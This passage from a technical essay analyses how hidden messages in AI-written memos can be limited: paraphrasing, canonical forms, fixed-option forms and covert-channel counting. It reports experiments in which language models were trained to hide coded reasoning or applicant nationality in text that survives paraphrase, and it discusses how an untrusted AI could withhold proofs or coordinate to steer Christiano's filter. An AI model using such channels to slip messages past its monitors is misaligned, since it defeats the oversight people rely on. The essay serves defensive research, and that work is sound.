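1. The rewriter produces T′ from G and from random choices that have nothing to do with M. So T′ can't tell anyone more about M than G does, even someone who has the key and knows the random choices.
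2. G can't convey more bits on average than its own Shannon entropy.
3. Perfect security means that the system's memos have exactly the cover distribution. Their meanings therefore have the same distribution as the meanings of innocent memos.

Together these give

hidden bits per memo ≤ H(G), the Shannon entropy of the meaning of an innocent memo

In the accounts system, the limit is 11 bits. For the example memo, we know only that the most likely meaning has probability 2^-20, so H(G) is at least 20 bits, but it could be much higher. Suppose half of all memos have one of 2^19 common meanings, each with probability 2^-20, and the other half have one of 2^59 rare meanings, each with probability 2^-60. The most likely meaning still has probability 2^-20, but H(G) is ½ × 20 + ½ × 60 = 40 bits.

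The third step fails if the sender is willing to be noticed. An accounts system that never wrote "No problems found" could pass 20 hidden bits in every reply, well above the limit of 11. But an inspector would soon become suspicious because every reply reported a problem.

### Small errors and long random walks

Two later results about rewriting seem to contradict each other. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proves that, under stated assumptions, a rewriter can erase any watermark without lowering the text's quality. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs undetectable watermarks and hidden messages that survive a rewriter's changes.

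Zhang and co-authors assume that the rewriter has one tool that judges whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt, and another that makes small random changes with a reasonable chance of keeping it good. The rewriter repeatedly makes a change and keeps it if the quality holds up. The proof also assumes that this random walk can get from any good answer to practically any other in a reasonable number of steps. After enough steps, the text is close to a random good answer and almost independent of where it started. A useful watermark detector must flag almost no unmarked texts, so it will very probably not flag this one either. The rewriter doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

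For instance, suppose a memo has 100 places where either of two words would do. At each step, the rewriter picks one of these places at random and chooses the word there by tossing a coin. After 1,000 steps, the chance that a particular place was never picked is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. So the chance that any of the 100 words is still the system's own choice is less than half a percent.

Christ and Gunn start from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that it survives damage. Ordinary redundancy creates a pattern that an inspector might find. Under cryptographic assumptions, a pseudorandom code produces strings that look random to anyone without the key, but a reader with the key can decode them even after random errors in a fixed fraction of the string. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also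 reports an undetectable scheme that survives random substitution of a small part of the text. Its reader needs neither the model nor the prompt, so an assessor can't assume that a reader must have them to recover a hidden message.

The results are compatible because they assume different limits on rewriting. The codes work when the rewriter changes no more than a certain share of the text, which keeps δ below 1. The random walk can change any amount of the text, as long as the final version is good. Any good answer may then replace any other, so δ is close to 1 and no hidden message survives.

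A student can use the random walk to remove a watermark from an essay because any other good essay will do. But a manager needs the memo about this shipment, so a judge who protects the manager's interests would reject any change to the facts or advice. The walk would then move only among memos with the same meaning, which paraphrases the text unusually thoroughly but preserves the writer's choice of what to say.

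The judge also has to compare each version with the original memo rather than the previous version. Otherwise, small shifts add up, and "might be late" could become "may well be late", then "will probably be late" and finally "will be late".

### Early tests on language models

The theorems describe an ideal rewriter that preserves only the meaning of a text. Real rewriters are usually language models instructed to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) ran an early test of how much hidden information these models remove in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*.

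They were concerned that a model might hide notes to itself in its written reasoning, and they first showed that such notes could help it. The model had to work out a user's politics from a birth year and an opinion of a past president, then give political answers that the user would agree with. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 54% of the time when trained to answer directly. The researchers then trained it to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election year, and its success rate rose to 80%. Beginning with one of the 18 sentences at random gave no improvement over answering directly, so the model was using the code and not just benefiting from a longer answer.

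To measure what paraphrase removes, Roger and Greenblatt hid random bits in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions, using six methods, including two adapted from watermarks. Their encoders could run any program and call language models any number of times, which was meant to make them stronger than a model working unaided. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each answer, a decoder tried to recover the bits, and GPT-4 judged whether the quality had dropped.

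After paraphrase, nearly every method delivered fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that most damaged the answers delivered more than 1 bit. At roughly four characters per token, 3 bits per kilobyte is about 5 bits for a 400-token memo, well below the 20 bits the theorem allows. But the six methods mostly hid their bits in wording or odd details, and a sender who chose among plausible meanings might do better.

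Some answers also leak far more than the average. Roger and Greenblatt treated each message as arriving either whole or completely scrambled. By their formula, an average of 2 bits from a 30-bit message means that the whole message arrives about 8% of the time. One of their methods did average 2 bits with 30-bit messages, even after they adjusted it to look less suspicious to a monitoring model. An assessor who took 2 bits as the limit for every answer would therefore be wrong for about one answer in twelve.

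The test also excluded methods aimed at the rewriter, such as text designed to make it leave a passage unchanged. Roger and Greenblatt reasoned that a laboratory could train its rewriter after fixing the sender's weights, so the sender could not adapt to the rewriter. They used an existing model instead of training one, and most assessors would probably do the same.

Paraphrase reduced the judged quality of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to general instructions by 8%, but had much less effect on the maths answers.

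### Codes in the wording and codes in the claims

Tests by Anwar and colleagues show more clearly which hidden messages survive paraphrasing. The researchers reused their loan applications, in which an applicant's nationality decides the outcome and the financial details alone predict it only about 70% of the time. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write summaries that encoded the nationality, and to decode it. They tested six codes separately, and the model decoded the original summaries with 100% accuracy for every code.

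A copy of the untrained model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per code. With a mild instruction, it had to keep every detail and standardise the style. With a harsh one, it had to disrupt every channel that a hidden message might use, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while preserving the content. The table shows how often the trained model still made the right decision:

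| What carried the code | After mild paraphrase | After harsh paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral summary, or a sceptical one that raises risks the application never mentioned | 100% | 95% |
| The same facts presented as strengths or as weaknesses | 100% | 100% |

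The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six codes, although four of them were in the formatting or wording. The harsh paraphraser damaged all four but barely affected the other two, because those were in the summary's claims, which a faithful paraphraser has to keep.

An accuracy of 38% is more worrying than it looks, because guessing would be right half the time, and a reader who does worse than that is still getting information. If that reader knew how the rewriter tended to change the words, it could reverse every decision and be right 62% of the time.

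The harsh paraphraser also damaged the summaries. A model that compared 600 originals with their paraphrases flagged 16% for losing or changing relevant content, compared with 3% for the mild version. One paraphrase changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000", and another changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones. "12 years" became "a decade and a half", and "full-time" became "permanent".

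These errors shifted decisions toward acceptance, because the vaguer text had lost some of the unfavorable information about applicants. Anwar and colleagues tested 2,000 summaries that contained no code, using a model trained to decide applications from ordinary summaries. After harsh paraphrase, the model accepted 74% of the applicants it should have accepted, up from 71%, but rejected 59% of those it should have rejected, down from 67%.

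The researchers used explicit examples to plant these codes, and they note that codes a model develops for itself may be noisier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also leave more room to slant the facts than, say, a calculation does. The experiment shows that paraphrase can fail, but not how often it would fail against a real system.

Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, likewise found that information carried by higher-level choices survives ordinary paraphrase better than information carried by particular words. Much of this difference disappeared when the paraphraser was told what to look for.

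Paraphrase can also serve as a test for hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic checked its model Claude Opus 4.6 for codes it might have picked up in training. The company paraphrased the model's reasoning, trained one copy of an earlier base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases, and compared their performance. If the second copy did worse, the original wording might have carried useful information. But the six codes show that either result is ambiguous. The copies can perform equally well because there was no code or because the code survived the paraphrase. The second copy can do worse because the paraphraser removed a code or because it garbled the facts.

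A rewriter can also expose a code without removing it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser on their coin-flip task to shrink the steganographic gap, the difference between what the intended reader and an outsider can use, and penalised it when the intended reader's answer changed. The paraphraser learned to write the coded information in a form the outsider could understand, which nearly eliminated the gap. This would help an assessor who wants to read the messages a system passes to itself. It wouldn't reduce the amount of information that gets through, and training such a paraphraser requires a task with known answers and a supply of coded texts.

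### Who should do the rewriting

Another copy of the suspect system would be a poor rewriter because it might share the system's secret code and carry the message over into the new wording. Roger and Greenblatt recommend a weaker model that can't read or write the code. Their maths results suggest that such a model can preserve the stronger model's work, including ideas it wouldn't have had itself. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's solutions, the paraphrases kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own solutions. GPT-3.5 did less well when it had only GPT-4's final answer and had to write the reasoning itself.

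But a weak rewriter can't distinguish an unfamiliar acronym that is a real term from one that encodes thirty hidden bits, so it will probably copy both. As AI systems improve, the gap between the best model and the best model that an assessor can trust may also widen, and Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that paraphrase might then reduce the text's quality too much.

The rewriter also needs an isolated machine, because it is now the last program to change the text. The rewriter is safer if it is never given the confidential accounts, since it then can't reveal anything about them that wasn't already in the memo, openly or in code. Roger and Greenblatt's better-informed paraphraser also received the question and kept only what was relevant to it. An assessor could do the same by giving the rewriter the question but not the accounts. The memo might contain instructions to the rewriter, such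 as to leave a passage unchanged, so the assessor should at least check that no long passage remains word for word.

A trusted person could instead read the memo, put it away and write a new one from a few notes. This is slow, but it might be practical for a laboratory that produces only a few memos a day. It also removes most of the original wording without relying on any model.

### Whose random choices

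A rewriter that follows a fixed rule may remove nothing. If it always changes "begin" to "start" and "start" to "begin", the reader simply swaps them back. Random changes work better, but the details matter. Consider again a memo with 100 places where either of two words would do, each carrying one hidden bit:

- If the rewriter swaps each word with probability 0.2, then 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits per place get through, or about 28 bits in total.
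- If it swaps each word with probability ½, nothing gets through to a reader who doesn't know which words it swapped. A reader who has the rewriter's random seed can undo the swaps and recover all 100 bits.
- If it ignores the original word and tosses a coin to choose a new one, nothing gets through even to a reader who has the seed.

So the rewriter should replace the system's choices rather than just alter them. The rewriter's random numbers should come from the assessor's own source, because a system that could influence them could use them to send hidden bits.

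An ordinary paraphraser falls between disturbing the original text and replacing it, because the original wording influences the new wording. In tests by Anwar and colleagues, the mild paraphraser's text shared roughly half to three-quarters of its adjacent word pairs with the original. Even the harsh version's text shared between a sixth and a third.

Dividing the work between two programs can separate a paraphrase from the original wording. The first program lists the memo's claims, and the second writes a new memo from that list alone. The original wording can then affect the new memo only by affecting the list, which an assessor can examine. If the assessor also fixes exactly how each claim must appear, the result is close to a canonical form, a single agreed text for each meaning.

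### What the reader loses

The effect of paraphrase depends on which differences count as differences in meaning. A sender can use any detail that the rewriter preserves as part of the meaning, but treating more details as style means the reader loses them too.

Hedges can carry part of a hidden message if the rewriter preserves them. "The shipment may be late" and "the shipment will probably be late" are different forecasts, and a manager might act on one and not the other. Suppose the figure of 20 bits for the example memo ignores such differences, and the memo makes three forecasts, each with one of four equally likely degrees of confidence. If these are independent of each other and of the rest of the memo, preserving the hedges lowers the probability of the most likely meaning from 2^-20 to 2^-26, which gives the sender six more bits.

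Figures involve the same choice. If the last three digits of an estimate are effectively random in innocent memos, they can carry almost ten hidden bits, and rounding to the nearest thousand removes them. Rounding does little harm to a rough forecast but would ruin an invoice. Figures that the system copied from the accounts are easier to handle, because a program can check them against the source and the rewriter can then leave them unchanged. The system's choice of which figures to mention could still carry hidden bits.

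Code gives a sender many places to hide information. Ten functions whose order doesn't matter can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, which is enough to encode nearly 22 bits. A rewriter could shuffle them, but only if it can tell that the order doesn't matter. Roger and Greenblatt note that telling whether two function calls can safely be swapped can take a deep understanding of the program. They also give the example of a large prime number in cryptographic code, which a rewriter might recognise as a possible hiding place but be unable to replace with another prime. They suggest discouraging such choices by giving the system a lower score when it generates its own prime instead of taking one from a standard library, or uses an obscure example where a textbook one would do.

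The writer of a mathematical proof can similarly choose the method, the order of the lemmas and the names of the variables. But a small change in wording, such as from "at most" to "less than", can make a proof false. If the proof is in a formal language, a rewriter can make larger changes, because a proof checker can confirm that the new version is still valid. Tests serve a similar purpose for code, though less reliably. An informal proof can't be checked this way, so a rewriter that can't follow the argument has to leave the difficult passages as they are, along with anything hidden in them.

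## Reducing the text to a canonical form

The original text can influence a paraphrase even when the prompt leaves the wording entirely to the paraphrasing model, as one prompt by Anwar and colleagues did. An assessor can remove that influence by choosing one standard text for each possible meaning before the system writes anything. That text is the canonical form of every text with the same meaning.

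A canonicalizer is a fixed function c that replaces each text with its canonical form. It has two properties:

- c(x) means the same as x.
- If x and y mean the same, then c(x) = c(y).

Reducing a fraction to lowest terms puts it in canonical form, so 2/4, 3/6 and 50/100 all become 1/2. Similarly, "the delivery was late" and "the shipment arrived late" might both become "Shipment status: late". Unlike the fixed rule that swapped "begin" and "start", a canonicalizer turns many texts into one, so nobody can tell from the result which text the system wrote, even with the key.

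### A limit that comes from counting

If a defence leaves N possible outputs, at most log₂ N hidden bits can get through. To prove this, suppose the system encodes a random ℓ-bit message for a reader whose key was fixed before the message was chosen.

1. Fix the key and any random choices the reader makes. The reader's conclusion then depends only on the output.
2. There are N outputs, so the reader can reach at most N different conclusions.
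3. There are 2^ℓ equally likely messages, and the reader can be right only if the message is one of those N. The chance of being right is therefore at most N / 2^ℓ.
4. This is true for every key and every set of random choices, so it is also true on average.

With 1,024 outputs, a reader might recover every 10-bit message, but would get a random 20-bit message right at most once in 1,024 attempts.

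A similar argument applies to secrets that are easier to guess. The reader makes one guess for each of the N possible outputs, and the chance that any one guess is right is at most the probability of the likeliest secret. Seeing the output therefore multiplies the best chance of guessing the secret by at most N. For a random four-digit code, 1,024 possible outputs could raise that chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10.

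The proof makes no assumptions about one-way functions or the sender's skill. It also applies to a sender who doesn't mind being noticed, unlike the 11-bit limit for the accounts system after a perfect paraphrase. That system has 2^20 + 1 possible replies, so a reply can carry at most just over 20 bits, however the sender behaves.

### Formats with a defined meaning

Canonicalization works well when a specification determines which differences matter. Internet data travels in packets, each with a header containing addresses and other control information. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) calls such data a structured carrier, because the protocol defines what it means. A warden can add a little noise to an image, which is an unstructured carrier, without spoiling it, but the same noise in a header could break the connection.

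The warden can instead use the specification to find the bits that make no difference. Suppose a header has four reserved bits that the receiving computer ignores. All 16 settings have the same effect, so a sender could hide four bits in every packet. A warden that sets the reserved bits to zero closes this channel, and the packet still works as before.

Programs that reduce network traffic to a canonical form are called traffic normalizers. A normalizer can zero unused, reserved and padding bits, put parts of the header in a standard order and even out the timing of packets (Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues, 2018, *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens*). Fisk and colleagues wrote both software that hides messages in network protocols and a warden that stops it. They conclude that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in structured carriers.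 They say human perception limits how much a warden can change images.

In describing a project on such wardens, Los Alamos National Laboratory argues for routing all traffic through them instead of waiting for a detector to flag a message, because the damage may already be done by then.

But most normalizers work from a list of known hiding places, and senders can look for places that aren't on it. Mazurczyk and colleagues describe senders who probe a normalizer to learn which fields it leaves alone, then hide messages there. They propose changing the active rules at random so that the sender's knowledge goes out of date. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (Chourib, Wendzel and Mazurczyk, 2021) describes an adaptive warden, which uses observed traffic to help choose which rules to activate. In a test against a sender with 51 hiding techniques, the warden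 delayed the delivery of 400 packets of hidden data but did not prevent it.

Network wardens rotate their rules partly because checking every packet against all of them takes time. An assessor with only a few memos a day could apply every rule to each one. But even then, N is unknown if the program passes on whatever its rules don't cover, so the counting proof gives no useful limit. For the proof to give one, the program has to extract the permitted values and build a new output from them alone.

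### One valid signature

A warden can't normalize a digital signature, because only the signer can produce a valid one and changing it usually makes it invalid. If the scheme allows 2^k valid signatures for each message, the signer can hide up to k bits by choosing among them. A scheme with exactly one valid signature per message prevents this.

RSA, a widely used public-key method, can work this way. In a toy version with the public numbers 33 and 3, s is the signature of m if s³ leaves remainder m when divided by 33. The signature of 4 is 16, because 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4. Cubing the numbers from 0 to 32 gives each remainder exactly once, so 4 has no other valid signature in that range. The signer can find the signature because it knows the secret factors, here 3 and 11, but it cannot choose a different one. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and sign a short digest of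 the message.

The inspector has to know that only one signature would pass for each message. A deterministic signing program isn't enough to ensure this. If the scheme accepts many signatures for a message, a corrupted program could send a different one from the one it was supposed to compute, and an inspector without the secret key could tell only that the signature was valid.

### What a trusted preparation phase buys

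Zero-knowledge proofs are a harder case because they need random choices. They let a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that answers customers' queries with a trained classifier and proves each answer correct without revealing the classifier. Malware on the company's server can leak the classifier bit by bit through the random choices in the proofs.

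They settle those choices in advance. In a preparation phase, the prover and the verifier each publish one message that commits them to values they will use later. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. In the execution phase, the prover must use the values it committed to and prove that it did. An observer who reads the exchange without changing it can reject any departure from the prescribed messages.

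Abdolmaleki and colleagues define freedom from steganography with a game in which a sender receives a random bit and tries to convey it to a receiver during the execution phase. A protocol meets the definition if, for every efficient sender and receiver, the chance that the receiver names the bit and the observer accepts the exchange is at most negligibly above one half. They prove that their protocol meets it under cryptographic assumptions.

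The preparation phase removes the min-entropy that Hopper and colleagues' theorem about inspectors requires, so the result is consistent with that theorem. Once the two preparation messages are public, nobody can efficiently find two different exchanges that the observer would accept for the same statement.

The protocol works if at least one of the two parties is honest during preparation, even if both cheat afterwards. So if the company prepares its server before the malware arrives, the malware can't use the proofs to leak anything. A party that is dishonest from the start can still hide something in its preparation message, but not in the proof that follows. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that if both parties cheat during preparation, no such protocol is possible, except for statements so easy to check that they don't need a proof.

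The guarantee also requires the statement to have a single witness, the secret that makes it true. If the statement is that a puzzle has a solution and the prover knows eight solutions, the prover could send up to three hidden bits by choosing which one to base the proof on.

In *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection*, Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2025) report a version in which each proof is a single message. The prover first publishes a public key. Even if it chooses the key maliciously, it can then find only one valid proof of each statement unless it knows two witnesses. Their construction assumes that a standard problem about noisy linear equations is hard. They use it to build a detector that passively monitors other computations for hidden leaks.

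These protocols work because a specification determines what each party should send, given its inputs and committed random choices. The only complete specification of an AI system's memo is the model that writes it, and the assessor suspects the model's weights. The preparation can be done before malware reaches a server, but a model may have learned to hide messages during training, which would leave no safe time for it.

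### Christiano's yes-or-no questions

In the blog post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) proposes a way to get a canonical answer from an untrusted system, even when only that system can find the answers. He imagines asking a hostile and very capable system to prove a theorem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

A simple program can check that a proof is valid. But a theorem has many proofs, and an AI system could pick one that also encodes a threat or a trick. So in Christiano's scheme the system gives its proof to a filter, which shows people only whether the proof is valid. The filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports at the end, so the system can't signal through its timing.

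People then identify one proof by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each put to a new system. They ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until they get a yes. Then they work out the proof bit by bit. Suppose the shortest proofs that the systems can find are 0101, 0110 and 1011:

| Request | Filter's report |
|---|---|
| A proof of length 1 | No |
| Length 2 | No |
| Length 3 | No |
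| Length 4 | Yes |
| Length 4, beginning with 0 | Yes |
| Length 4, beginning with 00 | No, so it begins with 01 |
| Length 4, beginning with 010 | Yes |
| The proof 0100 | No, so it is 0101 |

The result is the shortest proof the systems can find or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in dictionary order. If every system delivers a proof whenever it can, none of them can influence which proof is chosen.

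This takes two questions per bit, or two trillion for a proof a trillion bits long. Christiano estimated that a cleverer method would need only about 80. A search that halves the range of possible lengths each time finds the right length in about 40 questions, because 2^40 is about a trillion. The questioner then adds random constraints that each rule out half of all possible proofs. If the system can find N proofs, about N / 2^k of them satisfy k constraints. Another 40 or so questions find the value of k that leaves about one proof. In the last round the filter releases the proof itself, which is meant to be safe because the system can find only one proof that passes.

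The faster method doesn't produce a canonical proof. When a commenter questioned the arithmetic, Christiano replied that the method gives a uniformly random proof and can't give the lexicographically first one. A uniformly random proof would prevent hidden messages just as well, since the questioner makes the random choices.

Both methods have the same weakness: the filter can verify a proof it is given, but it can't verify that no proof of the requested form exists. Suppose the systems prefer the proof 1011. When asked for a proof beginning with 0, they withhold any they have, the filter reports that there is none, and the remaining questions lead to 1011. Without some reason to be honest, the systems can steer the process to any proof they can find.

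In Christiano's scheme, a system that delivers a valid proof is freed in a place where it can't affect our world, and one that doesn't is destroyed. He assumed that each system cares more about this outcome than about anything that might happen later, so it would never withhold a proof. One commenter asked whether the system could instead prove that its answer was the shortest, which would let the filter check an answer of "no". Christiano replied that there is probably no such proof short enough for anyone to verify.

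The other objections were mostly about the incentive:

- Vladimir Nesov argued that a system with the right incentives would answer honestly if people simply asked for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano replied that they could punish a lie only if they detected it. In his scheme the only way to lie is to withhold a proof, and the filter punishes every failure to deliver one.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, pointed out that the systems might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what others in its position would do. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested that they might all aim for the lexicographically first proof that contains a harmful message. Christiano answered that a system that withheld a proof would be sacrificing itself, and nothing the others did later could make up for that.
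- Wei Dai later suggested that the systems might commit to cooperating before any of them knew whether it would gain or lose by it. By then Christiano had changed his mind, and he replied, "This scheme doesn't work."

Christiano also withdrew the scheme in a note added to the post. He had conceded in an earlier note that nobody knows how to prove that a rational system would take the reward. It might refuse, for example, because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real reward depends on refusing.

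No incentive is needed when a trusted program can compute the canonical form from any valid answer, as it can with fractions. For a formal proof, the program could rename the variables and put independent lemmas in a standard order. That would remove some of the system's choices, but not its choice of proof method.

### Why ordinary language resists

English has no specification that determines when two texts mean the same thing, and people's judgements of sameness are too inconsistent to supply one. In the earlier gradual rewording of "might be late" into "will be late", a canonicalizer that gives each version the same form as the one before must also give the first and last versions the same form, so the manager can no longer tell a possible delay from a certain one. If the canonicalizer draws a line anywhere between them, two nearly identical sentences get different forms, and the system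 can send a bit by choosing between them.

An assessor could ask a language model to produce the canonical text and test it on many paraphrases of the same memo. If the results differ, the model isn't a canonicalizer. Even if they are all identical, the system being assessed might find other paraphrases that give a different result.

Even a perfect test for sameness of meaning would leave the system free to decide what to report. Suppose the accounts support twelve true findings about a supplier, and the memo has room for three:

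| What the system chooses | Possible memos | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which three findings to report | 220 | 7.8 |
| Which three, and in what order | 1,320 | 10.4 |
| Which three, in what order, and which one to call most urgent | 3,960 | 12.0 |

A canonicalizer could list the findings alphabetically and delete the remark about urgency, which would bring the limit back to 7.8 bits. But a manager may well want to know which problem the system ranks as most urgent. Requiring all twelve findings would remove the choice of which three to report, provided someone else has established that there are twelve, because a system that draws up the list itself can leave some out.

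### A form with five fields

The assessor can avoid the problem of meaning by deciding in advance what the system may report. For the example memo about a late shipment, the system could fill in a form:

| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| Cause of the delay | Port, customs, carrier, supplier |
| Expected length | Under a week, one to two weeks, two to four weeks, longer |
| Confidence | Low, moderate, high, near certain |
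| Effect on costs | None, small, moderate, large |
| Recommendation | Wait, press the supplier, order elsewhere, cancel |

A form with five fields and four options per field can be filled in 4^5 = 1,024 ways, so each form can carry at most 10 hidden bits, whereas at least 20 can survive a perfect paraphrase of the memo. The system sends five numbers from 1 to 4, and a trusted program prints the corresponding words and ignores anything else the system sends.

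The 10 bits include the advice itself. A system that uses the recommendation to hide two bits can't also use it to give its honest opinion, unless the option that encodes those bits happens to match that opinion or several options are equally defensible. Hiding bits is riskier for the system in some fields than in others, so they are most likely to be in judgements that are hard to check. A manager can ask the port whether it really closed, but would find it hard to prove that the system's confidence should have been "moderate" instead of "high".

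Removing any field that the system doesn't need to control lowers the limit. If a trusted program can calculate the effect on costs from the accounts, the system controls only four fields, or 8 bits. Ruling out odd combinations lowers the limit much less. For example, if the program rejects any form that recommends cancelling over a delay of less than a week, it excludes 64 of the 1,024 forms, and the limit falls only to 9.9 bits.

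The form also leaves out the system's reasons and any cause that nobody thought to list. For some decisions this makes it much less useful than a memo. The designer will be tempted to add an "Other" option with a space to explain, which would undo most of the protection.

### How a form leaks

Small changes to the form can have very different effects on the limit:

| Form | Possible outputs | Bits |
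|---|---|---|
| Five fields, four options each | 1,024 | 10 |
| The system may also refuse to answer | 1,025 | 10.001 |
| The system may leave any field blank | 3,125 | 11.6 |
| The system chooses the minute within an hour when the form arrives | 61,440 | 15.9 |
| The system may add a comment of 50 letters and spaces | 1,024 × 27^50 | 248 |

A single short comment can therefore carry far more hidden information than everything else on the form. Number fields pose a milder version of the same problem. An exact amount between 0 and 99,999 can carry 16.6 bits, while a choice of four ranges can carry only two.

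If an optional field has four choices, leaving it blank is a fifth. This is easy to overlook because a blank looks like the absence of information. A form that lets the system add any number of rows can carry more hidden information, because the number of rows is also a signal and each row adds its own choices.

Some assessors may prefer to have the system write a full memo and a second model fill in the form from it. The memo could then influence the second model, for example by including instructions to tick particular boxes. This doesn't break the 10-bit limit, because the counting proof already allows the system complete control over which form comes out, but the form may not be a faithful summary of the memo. The limit fails if the second model writes the form's wording, because the memo could then influence the spelling, the spacing or the use of invisible characters. So the second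 model, like the system, should send only numbers to the trusted program. The readers must also never see the original memo, because it still contains everything that the form removed.

A refusal can carry almost no hidden information if it always looks the same, but a refusal with an explanation adds another free-text field where a message could be hidden. Similarly, if the program tells readers why it rejected a form, or how many attempts the system needed, the system can send a hidden message by choosing which errors to make.

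Christiano's rule about timing handles delay and can also handle refusal. The program accepts the system's five numbers until a deadline and prints the form at a fixed time after the deadline, even if the numbers arrive early. If no valid numbers have arrived by the deadline, it prints a default form. If the default is one of the ordinary 1,024 forms, readers can't distinguish a refusal from an answer and the limit stays at exactly 10 bits, but a manager may act on advice that the system never gave. A separate "no answer" form avoids that mistake and raises the limit by about a thousandth of a bit.

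## Counting the bits that remain and wording the certificate

A limit of 10 bits per form is reliable only if the assessor has counted everything that readers can see. Its usefulness also depends on how many forms they see and what they could do with 10 bits. Engineers have used covert-channel analysis to deal with similar problems in operating systems since the 1970s.

### Covert channels in operating systems

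Lampson sorted a program's possible leaks into three groups: storage that another program can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the rest of the machine. Under this scheme, the wording of a memo is a legitimate channel that the system may misuse. The US Defense Department later adopted a broader definition of a covert channel, which Gligor (1993) quotes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. It includes any channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy, so it covers hidden messages in a memo if the policy forbids them.

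To stop all leaks, engineers would have to find every channel, and Lampson doubted that there is a rigorous way to do that in any system of even moderate complexity. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it leaks. Given any program P that has no access to a secret, we can build a new program that runs P silently and then prints the secret if P finishes. The new program leaks exactly when P finishes, so anyone with a perfect leak detector could work out which programs finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. The proof doesn't apply to a language model that reads a limited prompt and writes at most 400 tokens, because it always finishes and an assessor could in principle try every prompt, though in practice there are far too many.

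Lampson mentioned a cheaper alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels. Gligor's guide, known as the Light Pink Book after the colour of its cover, turns this into a policy for military computers:

- Eliminate channels that can carry more than 0.1 bits per second, wherever possible.
- Reduce any channel that has to remain to 1 bit per second or less, again where possible.
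- Audit the use of channels above 0.1 bits per second.
- Ignore channels below 0.1 bits per second.

Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies these numbers and gives two examples to show how much the right limit depends on what the computer holds. A channel of 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a computer with 10,000 large satellite images, because after an hour it would have leaked less than 0.2% of them. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If the key is in use for eight hours, Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second.

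The thresholds would not help with memos. If the system can choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 16.6 bits and a 400-token memo about 6,600. One such memo a day averages 0.077 bits per second, which is below the policy's thresholds, but each memo could hold fifty 128-bit keys. A certificate for text should therefore limit the total number of bits rather than the rate.

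The nearest current equivalent of the Light Pink Book's advice is probably SC-31, a control in the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the control statement, which CSF Tools reproduces in *SC-31*, organisations are to look for potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The statement gives no acceptable rate. None of the catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines includes the control, so each organisation must decide whether to apply it.

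Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005), in *Belief in Information Flow*, mention wording that suits a certificate better: "at most k bits leak per execution of the program". The assessor then has to work out k and limit the number of executions.

### Counting what readers can observe

For text, the assessor can calculate the limit in four steps:

1. List everything about the output that readers can observe and the system can influence, including its wording, length, layout, timing and order, and whether it arrives at all.
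2. Count the combinations that could occur. Call this number N.
3. Take log₂ N, which is the limit in bits for one output.
4. Add the limits for all the outputs that the same readers may combine.

Suppose the system reports on four suppliers each week, using the form with five fields for each supplier. It can refuse to complete any of the forms, it chooses their order, and it delivers them together on any of the five working days:

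| What the system controls | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The entries on four forms, or a refusal | 1,025^4 | 40.0 |
| The order of the forms | 24 | 4.6 |
| The day of delivery | 5 | 2.3 |
| Everything together | 1,025^4 × 120 | 46.9 |

A trusted program that sorts the forms alphabetically and always releases them on Friday removes almost seven bits. Managers lose only the chance to get the forms earlier in the week.

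Counting combinations avoids some double counting. For example, a refused form has no entries, so refusal adds one possibility per form rather than a whole bit. An assessor who counts each feature separately and adds the results gets a limit that is too high but still safe. Leaving out a feature is worse, because the system can then exceed the certified limit.

Features that nobody thinks of as content are easy to miss. Gligor describes operating systems that number each new process one higher than the last. A program can tell from a gap in its own process numbers whether another program has started a process, and the two programs can communicate this way at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random makes the rate negligible. A serial number on a form could likewise reveal how many attempts the trusted program rejected, so the program should number only the forms it releases.

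The count should include everything the system could send, even if it has never sent it. A system that has used only 30 of the 1,024 possible forms could start using the others at any time. Gligor similarly advises engineers to estimate a channel's maximum bandwidth as if there were no noise and no other programs running.

### Adding up the outputs

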